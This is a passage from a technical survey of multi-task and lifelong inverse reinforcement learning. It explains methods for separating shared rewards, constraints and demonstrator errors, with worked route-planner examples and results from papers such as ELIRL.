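Work in 2026 bounded the total loss over all tasks instead of the number of large mistakes. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave a fast algorithm whose total loss is at most proportional to d, however many tasks arrive. The algorithm updates its estimate after every correction, taking longer steps in directions that earlier corrections have not covered. An AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main result from a single prompt. A month later, *Optimal and Efficient Online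 Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) reduced the total to less than 13√d when the weight and feature vectors have length at most 1. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The problem in both papers has no separate task reward, but a known one would cancel in the same subtraction as before.

Cai and colleagues also point out that the person doesn't have to be an expert. The subtraction only requires the person's choice to be at least as good as the learner's by the person's own preferences. A commuter who replaces a bad route with a mediocre one still provides a valid cut.

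### A reward that can train a new agent

These guarantees apply to rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, tested the same split with neural networks. They took the task rewards from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. For the standing part, which they call the common-sense reward, they chose two simple rules, one that rewards moving the gripper at a target speed and one that rewards keeping the total size of the motor commands near a target. These rules have little to do with common sense, but they apply equally to every task, so they should be easy to transfer.

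Glazer and colleagues trained experts on the sum of the two rewards, then tried to recover the standing reward with adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a policy together. Each task t has its own policy and known reward r_t, and all tasks share one learned reward f. The discriminator, which distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the policy's, uses f + r_t where ordinary adversarial IRL uses f alone.

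With 60,000 trajectories from a single task, the agent trained alongside the reward learned to move at the target speed, so the method succeeded by the usual standard of imitation. But the reward it learned was almost useless. When Glazer and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch on the final reward, that agent did not learn to move at the target speed, even in the same task with the same target position. The correlation between the learned and true standing rewards was only 0.18.

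They then varied the demonstrations. The table shows how close new agents came to the target speed and command size, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Source of the standing reward | Where the new agent was tested | Speed | Command size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unseen task | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Five targets in one task | New targets, same task | 0.82–0.93 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Five targets in one task | Other tasks | 0.20–0.50 | 0.43–0.63 |
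| Six tasks, five targets each | Unseen task | 0.86 | 0.92 |

A standing reward learned from one task was about as useful in other tasks as no standing reward. The reward learned from six tasks correlated with the true one at 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for command size. The new agents completed the unseen task in about 99% of trials.

The mathematics of adversarial IRL helps to explain the failure to transfer. If training on one task succeeds perfectly, f + r_t equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. With deterministic dynamics, this means that

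f = θ\* + γV_t(s′) − V_t(s),

where V_t is the value of a state to the expert in task t. The learned reward therefore contains information about the task, such as how useful it is to be near the drawer handle. These extra terms differ between tasks, so a shared f cannot match all of them, and θ\* is the part that fits every task. Five drawer positions discourage f from depending on one position, but f can still include whatever the positions have in common.

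This can't explain why the new agent failed in the original task, because the extra terms are potential shaping and leave the best behaviour there unchanged. The agent probably failed because the reward and the policy changed together. Late in training, the discriminator compares the expert only with a policy that already resembles it, so the reward can become inaccurate for a new agent's clumsy movements. Demonstrations with several targets may help by covering more situations. More data can't explain the improvement, since the successful runs with five targets used 50,000 trajectories, fewer than the failed run with one.

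Glazer and colleagues also tried multi-task adversarial IRL without the split, learning the whole reward for each task. This version reached only 14% of the target speed and completed the task in 67.5% of trials, even though it had demonstrations of the test task. The comparison is uneven because the method with the split also received the true task reward.

### When the task reward is wrong

Designers write task rewards and can get them wrong. An error affects repeated IRL because R_t no longer cancels. Suppose the route planner's centre has a park weight of 0.47 but the true weight is 0.3. The planner's task reward for the direct street is 0.5, but the commuter's meeting has moved and the street is worth only 0.2. The planner chooses the street and the commuter corrects it to the park. The algorithm then discards the side of the ellipse that contains the true weight and moves the centre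 from 0.47 to 0.83. However, the cut remains valid if the error in the difference between the two routes' task rewards is at most ε.

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers two reward functions that conflict because at least one is wrong. In its example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but usually chooses cake. Bayes' rule would multiply the probabilities of the two pieces of evidence, but if each source is confident, every possible reward gets a very low probability and the result is meaningless. Adding the rewards can also go wrong. If one reward gives cake 3 and pasta 2, and the other gives toast 3 and pasta 2, pasta has the highest total even though it is not the best option under either reward.

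Their method, multitask inverse reward design, builds on the observation that designers adjust a reward until it produces good behaviour in the environments they test. The behaviour is therefore better evidence than the numbers. The method combines the two rewards in three steps:

1. Draw a random fraction b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, generating each one with the soft-optimal policy for the first reward with probability b, and with the policy for the second reward otherwise.
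3. Use maximum causal entropy IRL to fit a single reward to the whole set.

Repeating these steps gives a distribution over rewards. The policy for each sampled reward has average features between those of the two original policies. For example, if both original policies use soap equally often when washing dishes, so does the policy for every sampled reward. This blending is useful here, although it spoils a single reward fitted to mixed intentions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also proved that no sampled reward leads to a worse true outcome than the worse of the two original rewards.

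They tested the method in a small simulated kitchen, where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. One reward strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. With a planner designed to keep options open, the method led the agent to make dough, which both cake and toast require. This is sensible if one of the rewards is right. But if each reward is too high for the food it favours, pasta may be best, and making dough uses up the flour. With a variant that mixes the two rewards feature by feature, the agent kept the flour. The variant can therefore cope with more kinds of error, but it gives the agent less guidance.

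Whether to add two rewards or look for a compromise depends on what they represent. Adding is correct if they are separate parts of what the person wants, measured on the same scale. If they are two attempts to describe the same preferences, adding counts the shared parts twice and lets the reward with larger numbers dominate. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, because a task reward that a designer has adjusted until the behaviour looks right may already include some of the standing preferences. The method also needs known dynamics and a full IRL run for every sample, which takes a lot of computation outside small environments.

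### When the two parts do not add

Some standing preferences are limits, which a fixed penalty may not represent. Suppose a commuter allows herself to use a toll road on at most half of all mornings. The toll road is worth 5 more than the alternative on workdays and 2 more on shopping days, and she uses it half the time in both tasks. An optimal planner would accept this mixture only if the penalty made the two roads equally good, so the penalty would have to be 5 on workdays and 2 on shopping days.

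Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, proved that even when the task rewards are known, there may be no single penalty that explains optimal behaviour in two tasks with the same limits. If the limit is an absolute ban that the person can always obey, a sufficiently large penalty works for every task.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, solve this problem by learning one shared cost and giving it a different weight in each task. Their method knows each task's reward and looks for behaviour that would have earned more reward but that the expert avoided. It alternates between finding the best policy for each task under the current limit and changing the cost to penalise what these policies do more than the experts.

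They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with ten tasks, each with its own route. The robot could pass through the walls, but the experts treated them as forbidden. The cost learned from demonstrations of one task included imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks, because the method also penalised places that the expert had no reason to visit. Averaging costs learned separately from each task also failed. Training one cost on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls. As in Glazer and colleagues' experiments, a single function had to be trained on the tasks together.

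Without the task reward, an observer can't tell whether the walker went around the flower bed to protect the flowers or to enjoy a longer walk. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) raises a similar objection to learning limits as penalties, since an action may have been chosen to avoid the penalty, to serve the task, or both. Lindner and colleagues avoid the question by assuming only that every demonstration respects the limits. Any mixture of safe policies is then also safe, because the limits apply to average costs. If one demonstrator uses the toll road on 20% of mornings and another on 50%, a planner can safely choose any frequency in between.

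This approach needs no task rewards, but it allows only mixtures of the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues object that the resulting policy may perform very badly in a new task. Lindner and colleagues proved that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. To use the toll road on 60% of mornings, a planner therefore needs either more varied demonstrations or some knowledge of what the demonstrators were trying to do.

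## Telling different goals from different errors, from 2018

Two demonstrators may act differently because they want different things, or because one of them plans badly, misjudges the odds or acts carelessly. The methods described so far attribute most differences to the reward and treat mistakes as random noise. A planner that acts on the inferred reward may therefore repeat people's mistakes instead of pursuing what they want.

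Even when errors are just random noise, people with different goals can behave the same way. Suppose commuter A prefers walking to driving by 2 units but chooses carelessly, with an inverse temperature of 0.5. Commuter B prefers walking by only 0.5 units but chooses carefully, with an inverse temperature of 2. The probability of walking is 1 / (1 + exp(−inverse temperature × preference)). The product is 1 for both commuters, so both walk on 73% of mornings.

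| Commuter | Preference for walking | Inverse temperature | Walks | Walks if driving earns 1 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 62% |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 27% |

We can tell A and B apart by offering a payment of 1 unit for driving, because the size of the payment is known. A should still walk, while B should now drive. A longer record of ordinary mornings would not distinguish them.

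Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf gave each task its own inverse temperature, but had to fix the scale of the rewards by convention. That convention is harmless if a planner only ranks one person's options. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a learner that assumes the wrong temperature still ranks policies correctly, provided the demonstrator follows Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's softmax model, also called Boltzmann rationality. The scale matters when the planner adds a known reward or weighs one person's interests against another's.

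Systematic errors are more damaging. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), even a slightly wrong discount factor or model of the dynamics can make the inferred reward wrong. In the original commuter example, walking earned 0, driving 1 and the train 4, and a discount factor of 0.5 led to walking on 73% of mornings. An impatient commuter with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.1 values walking at 0.4 and walks on 35% of mornings. An observer who assumes 0.5 can explain this by lowering the reward for walking to −1.6. If the footpath then led straight to the office and a parking charge reduced the reward for driving to −1, the commuter should walk, but driving would score higher under the inferred reward.

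### Why neither data nor simplicity settles it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data is enough to infer a person's errors and rewards together without further assumptions. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and the planner p is a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and limitations. An observer who knows the person's policy π looks for pairs with p(R) = π.

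Every possible reward can be paired with a planner that produces the person's policy π, because the planner could ignore the reward and always output π. More data can't help, since the observer already knows what the person would do in every state. Whatever an assistant does, there is a reward that fits the person's behaviour and makes the assistant's loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

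A common remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it. Four pairs that fit a commuter's behaviour illustrate the problem.

| Planner | Reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Plans fairly well, with human biases | Depends on health, time and money | The reasonable one |
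| Produces the observed actions whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | No preferences |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each observed action, 0 for others | Fully rational |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each observed action, 0 for others | Fully irrational |

Applying the planner to the reward generates the policy, so a program for any of these pairs needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy. Another short addition turns that program into one for any of the last three pairs, so each of them is almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Similarly, if (p, R) fits, so does a pair with reward −R and a planner that reverses the reward's sign before applying p. The two pairs are about equally complex, so simplicity can't distinguish what people want from what they want to avoid.

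The argument assumes that:

- the observer knows the environment and the complete policy, but nothing else about the person;
- the planner can be any function from rewards to policies;
- the preference for simplicity applies to the planner and reward together;
- the programming language can express a few basic operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, in short programs.

The last assumption excludes languages designed to give the true pair a one-character name. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help, because each of the last three pairs in the table has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward.

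Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex than the other three. They argue that this pair would have to specify the size of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about rationality also differ between cultures, and even one person's change, so the policy alone does not determine them. If the conjecture is false, simplicity may leave a tie instead of favouring a wrong answer. The result about opposite rewards does not depend on the conjecture.

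Knowing how a person reaches decisions could help distinguish their goals from their errors. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win and judge her chances from the cards, or she may want Bob to win and judge his hand from his confident manner. Different calculations would lead her to the same action. An observer who could read the calculation would still need to know what its symbols mean. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational, and that observation can't provide these assumptions.

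### Learning a bias from many tasks

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether data from many tasks could replace a detailed model of human error. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. That assumption alone is not enough, because a demonstrator who maximises R in every task behaves the same as one who minimises −R. They therefore also assumed either that the rewards of some tasks are known or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

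Their planner is a value iteration network, a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. Gradient descent can adjust either the network or the reward until the output matches the demonstrator's policy. When the rewards of 7,000 tasks are known, the method trains the network on those tasks, then holds it fixed and infers the rewards of another 1,000. When no rewards are known, it first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together on 8,000 tasks.

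Shah and colleagues simulated six demonstrators in small mazes. One was optimal, two overvalued immediate rewards, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident. Each also had a noisy version. The table shows how much true reward an optimal planner earned when it optimized the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

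| Method | Without noise | With noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learn the planner, near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Learn the planner, neither | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but the gains were modest. A researcher who knew only whether the demonstrator was noisy could choose the better fixed assumption and earn 85.7%. Learning with known rewards improved on this by 3.8 points, and learning from a near-optimal start by 0.7. Almost all of the 3.8-point gain came from the two noisy demonstrators who overvalued immediate rewards.

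The network's inaccuracy had a larger effect than this. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned ones. The exact planner also averaged 95% for the five biased demonstrators without noise, even though it ignored their biases. Shah and colleagues suspect that these biases did little harm because the demonstrators still reached the best square and so revealed where it was. Tests in these mazes may therefore understate the benefit of modelling bias.

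The last row of the table shows the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The version without known rewards or a near-optimal start inferred almost useless rewards. Yet when Shah and colleagues moved the walls, this version predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version with a near-optimal start. Accurate predictions in a new environment therefore don't show that a method has separated the reward from the planner.

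Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, used tasks with known rewards to train a network that maps behaviour directly to rewards, without learning a planner. On Shah and colleagues' mazes, the network came close to the maximum for every demonstrator and always matched or beat the learned planner, which suggests that the inaccurate planner was the main obstacle in 2019.

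The method also worked on simulated robot tasks, with training data from 1,280 tasks. In one test, the robot had to pick up an object and place it at a target, but the demonstrator only reached toward the target. A policy trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods made no progress.

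These results depend on known rewards and on demonstrators behaving the same way when the network is trained as when it is used. The first condition is easy to meet in a simulator but harder with people. Suppose a researcher asks people to fetch a cup and labels the training data with a reward for doing so. If some people walk around a clean carpet to protect it, the label omits that goal, and the network may learn to treat such detours as errors.

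### A shared goal and individual styles

A narrower approach assumes that all demonstrators share a goal but pursue it in different styles. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, modelled the reward behind style i as

R_i = R_0 + α_i S_i,

where R_0 is the shared task reward, S_i is the style reward and α_i is a chosen weight. They trained both parts with adversarial IRL and penalised large style rewards, which encourages the task reward to account for whatever the styles have in common. The method needs to know the style of each demonstration, and assumes that every demonstrator performs the task nearly optimally.

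Chen and colleagues first used two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum on a cart, with 20 styles such as leaning left or right, and moving a one-legged robot forwards by hopping or crawling. The inferred task rewards had correlations of 0.998 and 0.943 with the true ones, compared with 0.51 and 0.89 for ordinary adversarial IRL. For the 20 pendulum styles, the inferred style rewards had an average correlation of 0.78 with the true ones, compared with 0.64 when adversarial IRL learned each style separately. The demonstrations came from agents trained on a task reward plus a style reward, so they suited the model well.

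In a further test, ten people guided a robot arm through three table tennis strokes. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. It returned 90% with topspin, its best stroke. The learned task reward also scored successful returns higher than altered recordings in which the return failed.

The method separates what demonstrators share from what they don't, but this may not separate their goals from their errors. If every player stands too close to the table, the shared task reward can include that mistake. A style reward might equally represent a preference, a habit or a misunderstanding.

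*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) treats individual differences in reward as errors and also lets demonstrators differ in how carefully they act. Demonstrator i acts on β_i(r + ε_i), where r is the shared reward, ε_i is the demonstrator's bias, and β_i is an inverse temperature that is higher for more careful demonstrators. More careful demonstrators have more influence on the estimate of r. In a grid world with five demonstrators, policies from this method earned 30.3% more reward on average than those from maximum entropy IRL. In the video game Space Invaders, adding recordings of human players to simulated expert play raised the method's score from 768 to 910, while a comparable method without the extra parameters stayed at about 755.

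However, rewards other than the true one are also solutions. The split between r and the biases is as ambiguous as Li and Burdick's split between baseline and task rewards, and the scale is as ambiguous as it was for commuters A and B. A solution could even set r to zero and explain everyone's behaviour by their biases. Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large biases in their neural version to discourage this, but they do not guarantee a better estimate of the reward than ordinary IRL.

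### One reward, several planning horizons

Demonstrators may also share a reward but plan different distances ahead. For example, some doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others, perhaps because they give more weight to immediate changes in a patient's condition. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) inferred one shared reward and a separate discount factor for each expert.

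Simply maximising the advantage of the experts' actions can assign the same discount factor to experts who behave differently. Yao and colleagues' first algorithm therefore finds the states where the experts' policies can be told apart, then maximises the smallest advantage in those states. Their second algorithm, for soft-optimal experts, searches for discount factors under which a single reward explains every policy. Each additional expert adds one equation per state-action pair but only one unknown value per state, plus an unknown discount factor, so wrong discount factors become harder to reconcile with a single reward.

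Yao and colleagues tested this in three small environments, using exact soft-optimal policies and trying discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three experts, only the true discount factors allowed a reward that explained all of them. With two experts in the simplest environment, every pair of discount factors allowed a reward that explained both, and about 40% of these rewards transferred badly to new tasks.

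The algorithms themselves were less precise. The first algorithm recovered the order of the discount factors but not their values. Its rewards still transferred well, with average errors of 0.04 or less in all three environments. The second did as well in two environments but had an error of 0.21 in the simplest one.

Limited planning can also be modeled without discounting. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) infers an agent's goal along with how long the agent runs its planning procedure. This approach matched or outperformed Boltzmann models on travel routes, human utterances and chess moves. An inferred discount factor does not show whether a short horizon is an error. It is the same whether a patient who cares little about next year is making a mistake or expressing a preference.

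### Known limits and deliberate tests

Recent work often relies on outside information about the demonstrators' errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) showed that demonstrations from people of known quality can rule out rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, removed the need for the optimal one. Their method takes a bound ε_k on how much true reward each demonstrator k's policy loses and keeps only the rewards that satisfy every bound.

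Suppose the rewards for walking, driving and taking the bus are non-negative and add up to 1. One commuter splits trips equally between walking and the bus, another between driving and the bus, and each loses at most 0.5 on average compared with always choosing the best option. A reward of 1 for walking would give the first commuter a loss of 0.5 but the second a loss of 1, so the method rejects it. A reward of 1 for the bus satisfies both bounds, even though neither commuter is close to optimal under it. A reward of 0.5 each for walking and driving also satisfies both bounds, so more commuters are needed to decide between the two.

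Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues proved that with sufficiently varied demonstrators and tight bounds, the best policy under the true reward is nearly optimal under every remaining reward. They also constructed cases where maximum entropy IRL, with a suitable temperature for each demonstrator, keeps a fixed error no matter how small their own method's error becomes. Maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to frequent actions, including frequent mistakes. Their own method, however, needs someone to supply the bounds, and a bound that is too low can exclude the true reward.

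A robot can also influence which errors people make. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot asks for extra demonstrations that focus on particular features of a task. Its model assumes one reward throughout but treats the person's choices as more reliable for the features they were asked to consider.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies people who learn from distorted experiences. If the distortion is fixed, biased and unbiased people may be impossible to tell apart from their actions alone, even across different environments. If it depends on what they already believe, as in confirmation bias, the learner can tell them apart by setting all rewards to zero for a period.

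## Learning reward components from a sequence of tasks, from 2018

Most multi-task methods before 2018 needed demonstrations of every task up front and had to refit everything when a task was added. Clustering methods could use existing clusters to interpret a new trajectory, but Mendez and colleagues point out that these methods do not address how to update the clusters afterwards. Repeated IRL takes tasks one at a time, but it learns only the part of the reward that all tasks share and must be given the rest of each task's reward.

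A person might show a household robot how to load the dishwasher one month and set the table the next. The rewards for both tasks presumably penalise breaking a wine glass. Lifelong IRL is designed to learn such shared parts once and improve them as more tasks arrive.

### A dictionary of primitive tasks

The idea of reusable reward components goes back to 2013, when Mangin and Oudeyer modelled complex behaviour as a combination of simpler behaviours in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of a Dictionary of Primitive Tasks*. Similarly, a child watching a new ball game already knows how to run, grasp and throw, and only has to work out how the game combines them.

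Their fuller account, *Feature learning for multi-task inverse reinforcement learning* (2014), writes the reward parameters of task i as D h_i. Each column of D is a primitive reward function, and h_i gives the weight of each primitive in that task's reward. The algorithm compares the policy for each reward with the recorded actions, and alternates between gradient steps on D and on all the h_i.

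Mangin and Oudeyer tested this on a 10×10 grid with a separate reward for each of the 400 state-action pairs. They built 100 training tasks from five primitives, then gave the learner one demonstration of a new task. With the dictionary, the learner scored closer to the optimum than one that started from scratch, which often inferred rewards that made sense only near the demonstrated path.

Mangin and Oudeyer found that a simpler approach, inferring each reward separately and then using principal component analysis, a standard compression method, to find five components, did not work. They suggest that it failed because the distance between two sets of reward parameters is a poor measure of the difference in behaviour. Some components can end up representing differences that don't affect behaviour, such as those due to potential shaping.

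### Factoring the reward

The dictionary algorithm still works on all the tasks together. Mendez and colleagues' method, Efficient Lifelong IRL (ELIRL), takes them in sequence. The reward of a state in task t is θ_t · φ, where φ lists d known features of the state, and the weights are

θ_t = L s_t.

L is a table with d rows and k columns, and each column is a reward component that all tasks share. The code s_t has k numbers, one for each component. Low-rank models from 2021 use a similar factorisation but fit all agents at once. After N tasks, the ideal L minimises

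(1/N) Σ_t min over s_t [ −(1/n_t) log p(demonstrations of task t | L s_t) + μ‖s_t‖₁ ] + λ‖L‖²,

where n_t is the number of demonstrations of task t, ‖s_t‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the code, and ‖L‖² is the sum of the squared entries of L. The penalty on absolute values makes the codes sparse, which means that many of their entries are exactly zero. Without it, the components would be arbitrary, because any reversible mixture of the columns could produce the same rewards.

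This assumption is stricter than a shared prior, whose influence fades as a task's own data accumulate. The reward must be a combination of the k components no matter how much data the task has. Dividing by n_t also gives every task equal weight, so the penalty on a task's code is as strong with 1,000 demonstrations as with one.

### One task at a time

Minimising this objective directly would mean going back to every old demonstration whenever L changed. Mendez and colleagues avoid this with two approximations that Ruvolo and Eaton (2013) developed for classification and regression in *ELLA*.

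One approximation replaces a task's demonstrations with a quadratic function. ELIRL runs maximum entropy IRL on the new task alone to get the weights α_t, then expands the negative log-likelihood to second order around them. The first-order term is zero because α_t is already the minimum. What remains, apart from a constant and a factor of one half that the penalties can absorb, is

(α_t − L s_t)ᵀ H_t (α_t − L s_t).

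H_t is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In maximum entropy IRL, it equals the covariance of the feature totals over the trajectories that the model predicts. If changing the weights in some direction adds the same amount to every trajectory's reward, the variance in that direction is zero and the change is not penalized. H_t therefore measures differences between rewards by their effect on behaviour, unlike principal component analysis.

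The other approximation computes each code only when its task's data arrive, and leaves it fixed while later tasks change L. A new task then takes four steps:

1. Run maximum entropy IRL on its demonstrations to get α_t.
2. Sample trajectories from the policy for α_t, and estimate H_t from their feature totals.
3. With L fixed, find the code s_t that minimises the quadratic plus μ‖s_t‖₁. This is a Lasso problem, a regression with a penalty on absolute values, and is quick to solve.
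4. With all the codes fixed, find the L that minimises the average quadratic plus λ‖L‖².

Step 4 has an exact solution that depends on earlier tasks only through two running totals. The learner adds the new task's contribution to each total and solves a set of linear equations. Apart from the single-task IRL run, the computation for M sampled trajectories of length J grows as MJ + Md² + k²d³, regardless of the number of earlier tasks.

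### An update with two components

Suppose a route planner describes streets by their speed, quiet and greenery. It has learned one component from each of two earlier commuters, whose codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Component 1 rewards speed, and component 2 rewards quiet and greenery equally. A third commuter's demonstrations alone give α = (0.1, 2.0, 0.8).

To keep the arithmetic short, assume that H has no entries off the diagonal. Its diagonal entries, or curvatures, are all 1 for the earlier commuters. The third commuter's routes differ little in greenery, so that curvature is only 0.25. We set μ to 0.4 and ignore λ. The new code minimises

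(0.1 − s₁)² + (2 − s₂)² + 0.25(0.8 − s₂)² + 0.4(|s₁| + |s₂|).

The preference for speed is too small to outweigh its penalty, so s₁ = 0. Setting the derivative with respect to s₂ to zero gives s₂ = (2 + 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.2) / 1.25 = 1.6.

| Feature | Third commuter alone | Curvature | Component 2 | Estimate with code (0, 1.6) | Component 2 after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
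| Quiet | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.18 |
| Greenery | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.80 |

The estimate for greenery moves by 0.8 and the one for quiet by only 0.4, because the commuter's own data say little about greenery. Each weight in component 2 then becomes a ratio of totals over the commuters:

Σ curvature × code × α / Σ curvature × code².

For quiet this is (1 + 1 × 1.6 × 2) / (1 + 1 × 1.6²) = 4.2 / 3.56 = 1.18. For greenery it is 1.32 / 1.64 = 0.80. A fourth commuter would add to these totals, so the planner can discard the first three commuters' demonstrations. Component 1 stays the same because the third commuter doesn't use it.

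The update also changes the second commuter's reward, from (0, 1, 1) to (0.04, 1.18, 0.80), although that commuter provided no new data.

### How good the approximations are

Ruvolo and Eaton found that, despite its approximations, their algorithm was nearly as accurate as training on all tasks together, and more than 1,000 times faster, on problems such as land mine detection and exam score prediction. They also proved that the changes to L shrink in proportion to 1/N and that L approaches a stationary point of the expected loss.

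The proof assumes that tasks arrive independently from one fixed distribution. That assumption fails if a person teaches easy chores first or moves to a new house. Because every task has equal weight, the hundredth task has only a hundredth of the influence on L, so the components adapt slowly if the tasks change.

The quadratic can also approximate the likelihood badly. Suppose a commuter walks on all three recorded mornings. The likelihood keeps rising as the preference for walking grows, so the single-task search might stop at a preference of 10. The model then predicts walking almost every day, and the curvature is the variance of that prediction, about 0.00005. The quadratic penalises a preference of zero by only 0.005, whereas the true loss of log-likelihood is 0.69 per morning. The approximation therefore discards most of the evidence when the demonstrations are few and consistent,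 which is also when help from other tasks would be most useful.

### Objectworld and Highway

Mendez and colleagues tested ELIRL on two simulated environments with 100 tasks each. One of them, Objectworld, is a 32×32 grid with coloured objects in random cells. Each object has one of five outer colours and one of two inner colours, and affects the reward in the 5×5 square around it. Each task assigns rewards between −10 and 5 to two, three or four of the outer colours, and the inner colours are irrelevant. The learner receives 217 features that describe the distance to the nearest object of each colour.

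In Highway, 100 simulated drivers use a three-lane road at four possible speeds. Each driver prefers the left or right lane and the second or fourth speed, with random strengths. An optimal policy produced 32 demonstrations of each Objectworld task and 256 of each Highway task, all 16 steps long.

Mendez and colleagues trained L on between 10 and 100 tasks, then tested ELIRL on all 100, including those not yet used to train L. They used a new random environment for each task, so a reward that fitted only the original layout would score badly. ELIRL's rewards improved as L was trained on more tasks. Once there were enough tasks, they were more accurate than those from maximum entropy IRL and had a lower value difference.

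They also compared ELIRL with a method that models each task's reward with a Gaussian process, a flexible non-linear function. ELIRL did better after an additional step, described below, that updates the codes. Its advantage in speed was much larger.

| Method | Seconds per Objectworld task | Seconds per Highway task |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL | 16.6 | 18.3 |
| ELIRL | 17.1 | 21.4 |
| ELIRL with updated codes | 17.1 | 21.4 |
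| Gaussian process | 1,008.2 | 392.1 |

The single-task run in step 1 takes almost all of ELIRL's time, so sharing adds half a second per task in Objectworld and three seconds in Highway.

None of the earlier multi-task methods could handle this experiment, so Mendez and colleagues ran a smaller comparison with 30 tasks on an 8×8 grid and five demonstrations per task. The EM clustering method from 2011 took 1,239 seconds per task, compared with 1.1 seconds for ELIRL, and its rewards were less accurate. The lower accuracy is not surprising, since clustering assumes that many tasks have the same reward, and here every task had its own.

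The components were easy to interpret but did not match the five colours one to one. Mendez and colleagues show one component that responds to orange objects, one to green and yellow, and one to green, blue and yellow. Sparse codes favour components that are useful together, which may not be the ones a designer would choose.

ELIRL also worked with other kinds of task. One experiment used 40 Objectworld variants with different grid sizes and numbers of colours. Because their features differed, ELIRL learned an extra matrix for each variant to translate the shared components. This made the rewards more accurate than sharing only within a variant. In a continuous navigation problem with 50 tasks, Mendez and colleagues replaced maximum entropy IRL in step 1 with a method that doesn't need a finite set of states. ELIRL again did better than the single-task method after enough tasks.

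### Improving earlier tasks, or spoiling them

Each reward is L times a code, so a better L can improve old rewards without retraining. Ruvolo and Eaton call this effect reverse transfer. Mendez and colleagues measured each reward's error when its task first arrived and again after all 100 tasks, and found that the error generally fell.

It rose for some of the earliest tasks, which is negative transfer. Their codes were chosen for a rough early version of L, which had since changed. Suppose later tasks double the weights in the component for quiet streets. An old code of (1, 1), which weighted speed and quiet equally, now gives quiet twice the weight of speed.

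The learner can correct this by repeating step 3 for an old task whenever it has to perform that task. With the new L, the code becomes (1, 0.5) and the balance returns, apart from the effect of the penalty. Repeating the step takes about a hundredth of a second and doesn't require running IRL again. In both environments, it reduced negative transfer on the earliest tasks and increased the improvements on other tasks. However, the learner must keep α_t and H_t for every task, so storage grows with the number of tasks even though the computation for each new task does not. In Objectworld, each Hessian H_t has about 47,000 entries.

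Mendez and colleagues measured these changes by putting the inferred and true rewards on a standard scale and computing the distance between them. The results are therefore weaker evidence about behaviour on old tasks than the value differences are about overall performance.

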